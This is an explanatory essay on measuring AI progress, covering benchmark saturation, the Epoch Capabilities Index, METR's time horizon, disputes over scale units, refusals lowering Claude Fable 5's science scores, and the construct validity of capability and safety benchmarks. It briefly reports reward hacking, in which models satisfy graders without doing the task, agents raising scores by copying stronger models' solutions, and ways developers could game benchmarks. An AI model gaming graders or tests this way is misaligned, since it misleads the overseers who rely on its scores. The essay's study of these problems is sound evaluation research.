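When a benchmark no longer separates the best models, its users usually replace it. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines several benchmarks into an index of model intelligence, swapped two of its tests for harder versions to separate frontier models better. Zhu and colleagues had found that one of the replaced tests, τ²-Bench Telecom, had strong discrimination (0.90) but little headroom (0.11). VentureBeat reported that an earlier version of the index had already dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench.

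Replacement benchmarks don't last long either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that evaluations meant to be hard for years saturated within months, and that frontier models gained 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year. Wei warns in *Successful language model evals* that people abandon a benchmark that saturates too quickly, as happened to the language tests GLUE and SuperGLUE.

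This is the case for making a new benchmark as hard as possible. Ofir Press, a co-creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, is well known for advising designers to aim for very low scores at launch. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 replies that designers should instead ask what would raise scores, because developers will eventually find the easiest way to raise them.

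One of shash42's arguments concerns the common practice of getting low scores by running a strong model on the candidate items and keeping only those it fails. Suppose the model passes 70% of the candidates. The benchmark then consists of the other 30%, on which the model scores zero. If its failures were pure chance, an equally good new model would be expected to score 70%. As shash42 accepts, real failures are not pure chance, but even a little chance raises the new model's score. Say the first model always passes 60% of the candidates, always fails 20%, and passes the remaining 20% half the time. The filter keeps the items it always fails, plus half of the uncertain ones. An equally good model would then score about 17%, which looks like progress from zero. The filter also puts the model used for filtering at a disadvantage against equally good rivals that fail different items.

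The other argument is that models can score well by taking shortcuts. On some multiple-choice tests, a model can often pick the right answer without seeing the question because the wrong options look artificial. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model, and people read its scores as a sign of how well AI can automate AI research. According to shash42, the two leading agents mostly succeed by finding a stronger model's worked solutions online and training the small model on them. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy, so a high score is weak evidence that AI could improve the best models.

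Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers have a reason to find its shortcuts, and then nobody can tell what a rise in scores means. Designers sometimes dismiss shortcuts that current models don't use, but those shortcuts may be harmless only at launch. shash42 suggests looking for shortcuts before release, for example by training a small model on similar items or asking a coding agent to find exploits.

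The two sides are closer than they first appear. shash42 does not object to hard benchmarks, and points out that Press's own guide also recommends guarding against shortcuts, though only in a section of extra tips. A low launch score is useful when it comes from the difficulty of the task, because it leaves room to measure better models later. But aiming for a low score encourages filtering, and can produce a benchmark that cannot separate models because they all score near zero. The formulas for spread and headroom cannot replace the search for shortcuts, because a shortcut that only some developers have found also spreads out the scores.

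## One scale for many tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon

When developers move from a saturated benchmark to a harder one, they can't directly compare the new scores with the old ones. Some benchmarks are also too hard or too easy to separate certain models. GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 would both answer almost everything correctly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples to argue for a single scale that covers many benchmarks. Its method, which the research group Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a different scale, which measures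 a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues fit one curve to each benchmark:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

This is the curve from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items. C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b corresponds to an item's discrimination. The slope is high when a benchmark's items are all about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Ho and colleagues chose whole benchmarks because many have no public item-level results.

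Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. In the invented example below, an old model W was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new model Z only on a hard one, and X and Y on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | – | 0 |
| X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | – | 88% | 3 |

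Suppose the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The curve then converts scores on it directly into capabilities of 0 for W, 1 for X and 2 for Y. The scores of X and Y on the hard benchmark give two equations, α(1 − D) = −2 and α(2 − D) = 0, so D = 2 and α = 2. Z's 88% on the hard benchmark therefore corresponds to a capability of 3. The curve also predicts the missing scores, about 2% for W on the hard benchmark and about 95% for Z on the easy one.

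Real scores never fit exactly, so Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with three or fewer scores because these do little to connect the benchmarks.

Scores alone don't determine the scale, because predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The zero point is arbitrary. WinoGrande questions have two options, so a model that only guessed would score about 50% there and land near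 zero however weak it was. The published ECI expresses the same quantity in different units, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do for temperature.

A combined scale can separate models only at capability levels where at least one benchmark still separates them. Near 50% on WinoGrande, one extra percentage point corresponds to 0.04 units of capability. Near 98%, it corresponds to about 0.5 units, or almost a year of progress at the frontier, so a few errors in the answer key could hide a real difference. Models at that level have to be compared on harder benchmarks. But few models do well on the newest ones, so Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. The ten models they rated highest were within about 0.2 units of one another.

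Using many benchmarks also limits how much a developer can gain by gaming one of them. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of gaming by estimating capabilities twice, once from recent benchmarks on which at least one large developer had published a score and once from recent benchmarks on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two and a half months of frontier progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps of that size (the average p-value was 0.22), so the result is weak evidence of gaming at most. It is also only weak evidence that developers didn't game the benchmarks, because if they all inflated their scores on a benchmark by a similar amount, the fit would give that benchmark a lower difficulty and no model would look suspicious.

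### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues proposed a scale based on human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They put o3's horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An eight-hour horizon refers to the time people need, not the time the model works, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

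METR fits a separate curve for each model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes people t minutes. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left side by β. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, which gives

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

A model with α = 4 and β = 0.8 has a 50% horizon of 2⁵, or 32 minutes. For an 80% horizon, the left side is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the horizon falls to under 10 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this is item response theory again. The logarithm of human time replaces the estimated difficulty, and α/β is the model's ability. Raising 2 to the power α/β gives the 50% horizon in minutes.

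The January 2026 version of METR's suite has 228 tasks in 79 families. They come from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and from a set of shorter tasks that METR wrote. Nearly all involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program grades each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who attempted the tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate.

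Each model attempts each task six times. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task, and correct the scores.

The "half" in the definition is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on a particular task can be far from it. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time predicts the average success rate at each task length much better than it predicts whether a model can do a particular task.

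The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Accounting for people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because an average of successful times leaves out those who would have needed longest. If METR's contractors were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, all horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by it and leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

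A small suite is also easier to target. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42 noted that the original suite had only a few tasks in some length ranges, that many of the two-to-four-hour tasks were cybersecurity contests, and that descriptions of every HCAST task were public. A developer could therefore raise a model's horizon considerably by training it on such contests. The model would be better at cybersecurity, so the longer horizon would mislead only readers who take it as a measure of general software ability.

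### The shortage of long tasks

Fitting a logistic curve to a model's results requires failures as well as successes. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond theirs, and where it crosses depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) tried to prevent this by enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

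Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval spans a factor of about 12, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even if horizons double every four months. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it had become really hard to tell capability levels apart around this level. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours.

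METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). When METR added the model to its chart on May 8, it also added a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

Overlapping intervals make models seem somewhat harder to rank than they are. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and all the models attempt the same ones. If the long tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every strong model's horizon will be too high, but the models' order may still be right. Miller's item-by-item comparison also relies on models attempting the same tasks. It can't help when two models pass nearly everything, because few tasks are left on which only one succeeds.

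The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but these take a lot of expert time. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, not counting the time needed to design the tasks. The models may also have improved again by the time the results are in.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, 2026, presents evidence on public models' ability to contribute to AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update includes some tasks that are far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities still followed an exponential trend,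 but models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Adding such tasks extends the top of the scale, but may also change what it measures. Most short tasks in the old suite have answers that a program can check, while designing a good evaluation takes judgement. If the longest tasks also need the most judgement, a model could fail beyond a certain task length because of the kind of work rather than its length. Nguyen and Fithian had warned in October that new, longer tasks might not follow the old relationship between human time and difficulty for AI.

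### Whether one number is enough

Both scales describe a model by one number, which works well if models that are stronger in one ability tend to be stronger in the others. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor and a narrower one that combined knowledge with reading and writing. These findings can be reconciled, because several correlated abilities can produce the same scores as one general ability plus narrower ones.

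Later studies mostly used principal components. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and the second captures as much as possible of the rest. Ho and colleagues report that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a handful of components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. They also report that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, using almost the same data as the ECI, found that two components explain most of the variation. The first corresponds roughly to the ECI. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it is high for models that are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a common profile among Anthropic's Claude models.

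The ECI's errors follow a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models with images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers had optimised for different things. Overall, the single number predicts scores well, with an average R² (the share of variation the predictions explain) of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

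A first component can dominate partly because the sample includes both weak old models and strong new ones. Between 2023 and 2025, developers improved nearly every ability at once by training larger models on more data. Suppose each model's coding and vision scores are the sum of a shared quantity and a separate one for each skill, and each separate quantity has a variance of 1. Across old and new models, the shared quantity might have a variance of 9, so the two skills would correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among this year's leading models, its variance might be only 0.25, and the correlation would drop to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. One number can therefore describe several years of progress very well but be a poor guide to choosing among today's best models.

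A high rank on the index does not guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of the six models tested, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The tasks come from a single organisation, but the result illustrates that the index compares models with one another rather than with the demands of a job.

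Comparing the two scales with each other gives some support to both. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of METR's horizon from their capability estimates with an R² of 0.85, while the median for single benchmarks was 0.62. The formula they obtained is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

and it gives GPT-5 about three hours, reasonably close to METR's figure. But any two measures that improve with each generation of models will correlate strongly. The agreement would be more convincing among models released at about the same time.

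Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In some fields, the time a task takes humans may be the wrong measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this time predicted AI success poorly on video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of jobs.

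Naam (2026) emphasizes this variation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares horizons that other people extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This is a good argument against using the formula to predict how long a project an AI can take over at work. It is a weaker argument against METR's measurements, because the extrapolation goes far beyond the models that Ho and colleagues used to fit the formula, and METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work.

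### The dispute over units

People also do arithmetic with both scales, for example when they say that progress has doubled in speed. Gregory Lewis rejects this in the title of an August 2026 essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Comparing the sizes of two gains makes sense only if equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of capability, and nobody has an independent way to check whether they do.

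The ECI's equation makes the difficulty plain. Replace each capability C with exp(C), each difficulty D with exp(D), and write the curve as

score = exp(C)^α / (exp(C)^α + exp(D)^α)

The function predicts the same scores on an exponential scale as on the original one, so no benchmark result could favour one scale over the other. The ranking of the models also stays the same, but the gaps between them change. When Ho and colleagues included older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.61 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 0.99, or 1.6 times as large. On the exponential scale, the second step is 3.7 times as large as the first, and steady progress of 0.55 units a year becomes growth of 73% a year.

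One reply is that the original scale is the more useful of the two. Capabilities on it rise roughly linearly with time and with the logarithm of training compute, although neither was used to fit the scale. That is a good reason to prefer it for short-term forecasts, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the scale are equally important or that the trend will continue.

Another reply is to convert capability into something with a natural unit, such as the yearly reduction in the computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. This reduction depends only on which models are equally capable, and both versions of the scale agree on that. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate it by comparing models within narrow bands of capability. Their estimates ranged from a 2-fold to a 400-fold reduction a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Their main method, which relies on the linear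 scale, gave about 6-fold, with a range of 1 to 50. Comparing models within bands avoids the scale's units, but the data are too thin for a precise answer.

Claims about acceleration are harder to defend. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of frontier progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, but the same models could show steady progress on a scale that compressed the upper range. Their method for detecting acceleration also raised false alarms in 38% of simulated histories that contained no acceleration, so they recommend it only for flagging cases to investigate.

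The objection applies less obviously to METR's scale, because hours are a real unit. An eight-hour task takes people twice as long as a four-hour one, but it is uncertain how much better a model has to be to go from one to the other. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing log₂ t in METR's equation with a flexible rising curve, the same for all models, that turns human time into difficulty for AI. On families of tasks left out of the fit, their versions on average predicted success better than a straight line did on all 12 measures they used, mostly because of better predictions for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

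The curve was close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, since the fit doesn't use release dates. Their estimates of each model's ability, before any conversion into minutes, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly once rescaled (R² = 0.996), and better than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be an accurate record of ability with a slightly mislabelled axis. But the scale of an ability estimated from a logistic curve can be chosen as freely as the ECI's, and taking the exponential would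 again change the size of every step without changing any prediction.

### Refusals in the scores of Claude Fable 5

A model's score can also change for reasons unrelated to its ability, and a scale fitted to scores can't separate those changes from changes in ability. Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and kept flagged prompts from reaching the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that outside organisations testing the model through Anthropic's API received refusals for flagged prompts, and could choose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

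Vals AI, an independent tester, published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 ranked second, with 93.18%, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56% and the model ranked 94th.

Together, the two figures limit what Fable 5's ability at graduate-level science could be, though neither measures it directly. If both come from the same run, the gap of 37.6 points consists entirely of refused questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself. It got 55.56% of the full set right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89%. This accuracy isn't comparable with other models' scores, because the questions the classifiers removed were mostly on particular subjects.

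On a scale like the ECI, the two figures would imply very different capabilities. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, they correspond to values 1.2 units apart, more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the error but also hides it. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures, even though the GPQA Diamond score collapsed.

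The lower score is relevant to a chemist deciding whether to pay for Fable 5, who needs to know how often it will refuse. Neither score suits someone estimating how capable Anthropic's models have become. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, published separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed without Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well above the 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On all tasks, including those where Opus 4.8 was used, the pass rate was 22.0% for Fable 5 and 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

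## Whether fifty-six benchmarks measure what their names say

Claude Fable 5's science score on GPQA Diamond fell because the model refused questions, a cause unrelated to science. This was easy to notice because Vals AI had counted the refusals. Other mismatches between a benchmark's name and the causes of its scores become visible only when someone compares many benchmarks on the same models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares 56 benchmarks across 53 models, using a method psychologists developed for personality and intelligence tests.

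### Traits and methods in one table

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that scores on every test depend on both the trait the tester wants to measure and the method used to measure it, such as multiple choice. If two multiple-choice tests correlate, the cause may be a shared trait or the shared format, and that correlation alone isn't enough to tell which. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

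In the invented example below, a group of pupils takes four tests. Each figure in brackets is a test's reliability, meaning its correlation with a repeat of the same test.

| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Vocabulary, multiple choice | Arithmetic, written | Vocabulary, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Vocabulary, multiple choice | 0.50 | (0.90) | | |
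| Arithmetic, written | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Vocabulary, written | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.90) |

The two arithmetic tests correlate at 0.60, and so do the two vocabulary tests. These correlations are evidence of convergent validity and should be well above zero. They should also exceed 0.20, the correlation between tests that share neither trait nor method. A harder requirement to meet is that they exceed 0.50, the correlation between tests of different traits in the same format, as they do in this invented example. With three or more traits, the pattern of relationships among them should also be the same for every method.

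In the table, arithmetic and vocabulary correlate at 0.50 when tested in the same format but at 0.20 across formats, so sharing a format adds 0.30 to the correlation. If it added 0.50, the same-format correlation would be 0.70, and someone who used only multiple-choice tests might mistake the two abilities for one.

Most of the real data that Campbell and Fiske collected looked worse than this. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of something else. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike compared a social intelligence test with a test of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social test correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.40 with dissimilar parts of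 the alertness test. These results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

What counts as trait or method depends on the tester's purpose. A habit of agreeing with every statement distorts scores on one personality test, while another is designed to measure that habit. Similarly, refusals distort a science score but are what a refusal benchmark is designed to measure.

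### Benchmarks that nobody designed as a set

A complete table needs every concept measured by every method. This is impossible when separate teams build the benchmarks and describe their aims loosely. Desai and colleagues therefore gave each benchmark an "assigned concept", grouping those whose makers stated similar aims. The 17 capability benchmarks cover reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The 39 safety benchmarks cover bias, ethics, privacy, refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless ones, detection of unsafe text, and unsafe behaviour.

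The 53 models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and include closed models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered up to 1,000 items per benchmark. For every pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models. Psychologists usually check a new test against an established one, but hardly any AI benchmark has been validated. The team therefore compared the average correlation between benchmarks assigned the same concept with the average between benchmarks assigned different concepts.

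Desai and colleagues excluded eight benchmarks from the main analysis. Four, including the reading test BoolQ, had too little discriminating power, because the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. The other four mostly measured whether models followed the answer format. Desai and colleagues found these by comparing their results with those for three of the same models in HELM, a large benchmark collection from Stanford. On bAbI, for example, the prompt told models to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong. Of the remaining 48 benchmarks, 37 had the item-by-item right-or-wrong results that IRT requires.

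### Weak agreement among safety benchmarks

Benchmarks with the same capability label usually ranked the models similarly, while those with the same safety label often did not. The average correlation within a concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Among benchmarks of refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they combined the tables of right and wrong answers, hid 20% of the cells, and tried to predict the hidden cells in two ways. Both used the Rasch model from item response theory. One version gave each AI model a single ability θ for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate θ for each. To compare the two, the team used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than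 a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The gain from using two abilities is

ΔAUC = AUC with two abilities − AUC with one

A value near zero means that a single ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Mean ΔAUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 | 0.0019 to 0.0024 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 | 0.015 to 0.018 |
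| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 | 0.010 to 0.011 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 | 0.011 to 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 | 0.0319 to 0.0326 |
| Ethics and capability | 0.012 | 0.012 to 0.014 |
| Unsafe behaviour and capability | 0.016 | 0.015 to 0.017 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 | 0.021 to 0.022 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 | 0.006 to 0.013 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 | 0.060 to 0.064 |

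The gain is almost three times as large for pairs that share a safety concept as for pairs that share a capability concept, which agrees with the rank correlations. The intervals are narrow partly because they come from resampling items while keeping the same 53 models, so they leave out uncertainty about how other models would behave.

The Rasch model also simplifies heavily by assuming that each benchmark measures a single trait and that all items discriminate equally well. If two benchmarks measure the same ability but the items in one separate models more sharply, two abilities can fit the data better than one simply because each can have its own spread. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions probably fail for some benchmarks, and treat a high ΔAUC as a reason for closer scrutiny.

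The two methods sometimes give conflicting results. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, which tests whether models can tell if two records describe the same thing, rank models fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.57). Their ΔAUC is 0.063, about as high as the average for refusal and over-refusal.

Refusal and over-refusal also illustrate a limit of the Rasch model. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so their scores on the two kinds of benchmark correlate negatively, at −0.42 on average. A single trait, caution, could produce this correlation by raising one score and lowering the other. But under the Rasch model a higher θ always makes success more likely, so caution would look like two traits. When Desai and colleagues compared privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks with capability, they reversed the scores on those benchmarks to avoid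 this problem, but they don't describe doing the same for over-refusal.

Weak agreement can have causes other than bad benchmarks, including noise. If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. Campbell and Fiske included reliabilities in their table for this reason, but Desai and colleagues did not. They did remove benchmarks with very little spread in scores, but a benchmark could pass with a gap of just over 5% between the best and the median model.

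The labels are another possible cause. The "privacy" group contains one benchmark that compares models' ratings of how sensitive information is with people's, and another that checks whether a model will reveal someone's email address. A more capable model might do better on the first but, because it remembers more, worse on the second. "Unsafe behaviour" combines WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, with tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and there is no obvious reason for those scores to be correlated.

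Some constructs also have parts that need not correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up ratings of five signs, such as pulse and breathing. The total is useful even if the signs are unrelated. A safety score could work the same way if its designers specified its parts and how much each counts. Desai and colleagues therefore don't take weak correlations as evidence that safety benchmarks are badly made. But the correlations do show that one refusal or bias benchmark is a poor substitute for another.

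### Missing definitions

Choosing between these explanations would be easier if designers defined what they wanted to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked for definitions in 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they were testing, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Most (61.2%) treated the phenomenon as having several parts, so the structure of the total score matters.

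Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes papers that argued their tasks resembled real work or captured what users want. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These figures depend on the judgement of 29 reviewers, most of whom assessed their assigned papers alone. Two people reviewed each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

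Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to show that a benchmark can define what it tests well and still leave unclear which skill its scores reflect. Its makers explained that it tests mathematical reasoning and that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic, but they did not measure the two separately. The same rise in score could therefore come from improvement in either. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but much less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning in general.

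From the same review, *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) draws the harsher conclusion that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". This goes too far, because a benchmark can be valid before anyone has shown that it is.

### Reasoning and knowledge

Capability benchmarks correlate with one another but, leaving out summarisation, pairs with the same capability label correlated no more strongly on average than pairs with different labels (the difference was 0.00). Answers to individual items show a similar pattern. The ΔAUC for reasoning paired with knowledge (0.011) is between the values for two knowledge benchmarks (0.002) and two reasoning benchmarks (0.016), so reasoning benchmarks differ from one another at least as much as they differ from knowledge benchmarks.

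Desai and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not measure distinguishable concepts. This is true for their 53 models, but it doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Their sample mixes very weak models with strong ones, so general ability may hide the difference between the two skills, as it did for coding and vision in the earlier ECI example.

Suppose every reasoning and knowledge benchmark correlates at 0.9 with general ability. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark would then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, even if they had nothing else in common. Two reasoning benchmarks that also shared a specific skill might correlate at 0.85. After removing general ability, their correlation would be

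(0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.21

and the correlation between reasoning and knowledge would be zero. The raw difference of 0.04 would be easy to miss in averages over many pairs, although it reflects a real difference between the concepts. Desai and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that future work remove the first principal component before comparing benchmarks.

The study repeated its analyses separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of the nine main results held in both groups. The ninth, a control test, pointed the same way but was no longer statistically clear with half the models. The difference in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks grew from 0.21 in the older group to 0.38 in the newer one. The results therefore don't depend on old models. But the newer group includes both Falcon3 1B, a very small model, and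 Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the split does little to rule out an effect of general ability. A sample of models with similar overall scores would be a better test for that effect.

### The effect of answer format

Campbell and Fiske's warning about methods clearly applies to bias benchmarks, several of which score race and gender separately. If benchmarks measured gender bias well, gender scores from two benchmarks should agree more than race and gender scores from the same one. Desai and colleagues found the opposite, with correlations within a benchmark on average 0.72 higher than correlations between benchmarks for the same group.

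Some agreement within a benchmark is reasonable, because a model with racial biases may also have gender biases. But a correlation can't exceed 1, so a difference of 0.72 means that different benchmarks for the same group correlated at 0.28 or less on average. The benchmark's design therefore affected the rankings much more than the choice of group did.

The evidence about answer formats in general is weaker. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that a program matches against a key, and free answers that a language model judges. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they used only two formats, model-judged and all others, the coefficient for format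 rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058.

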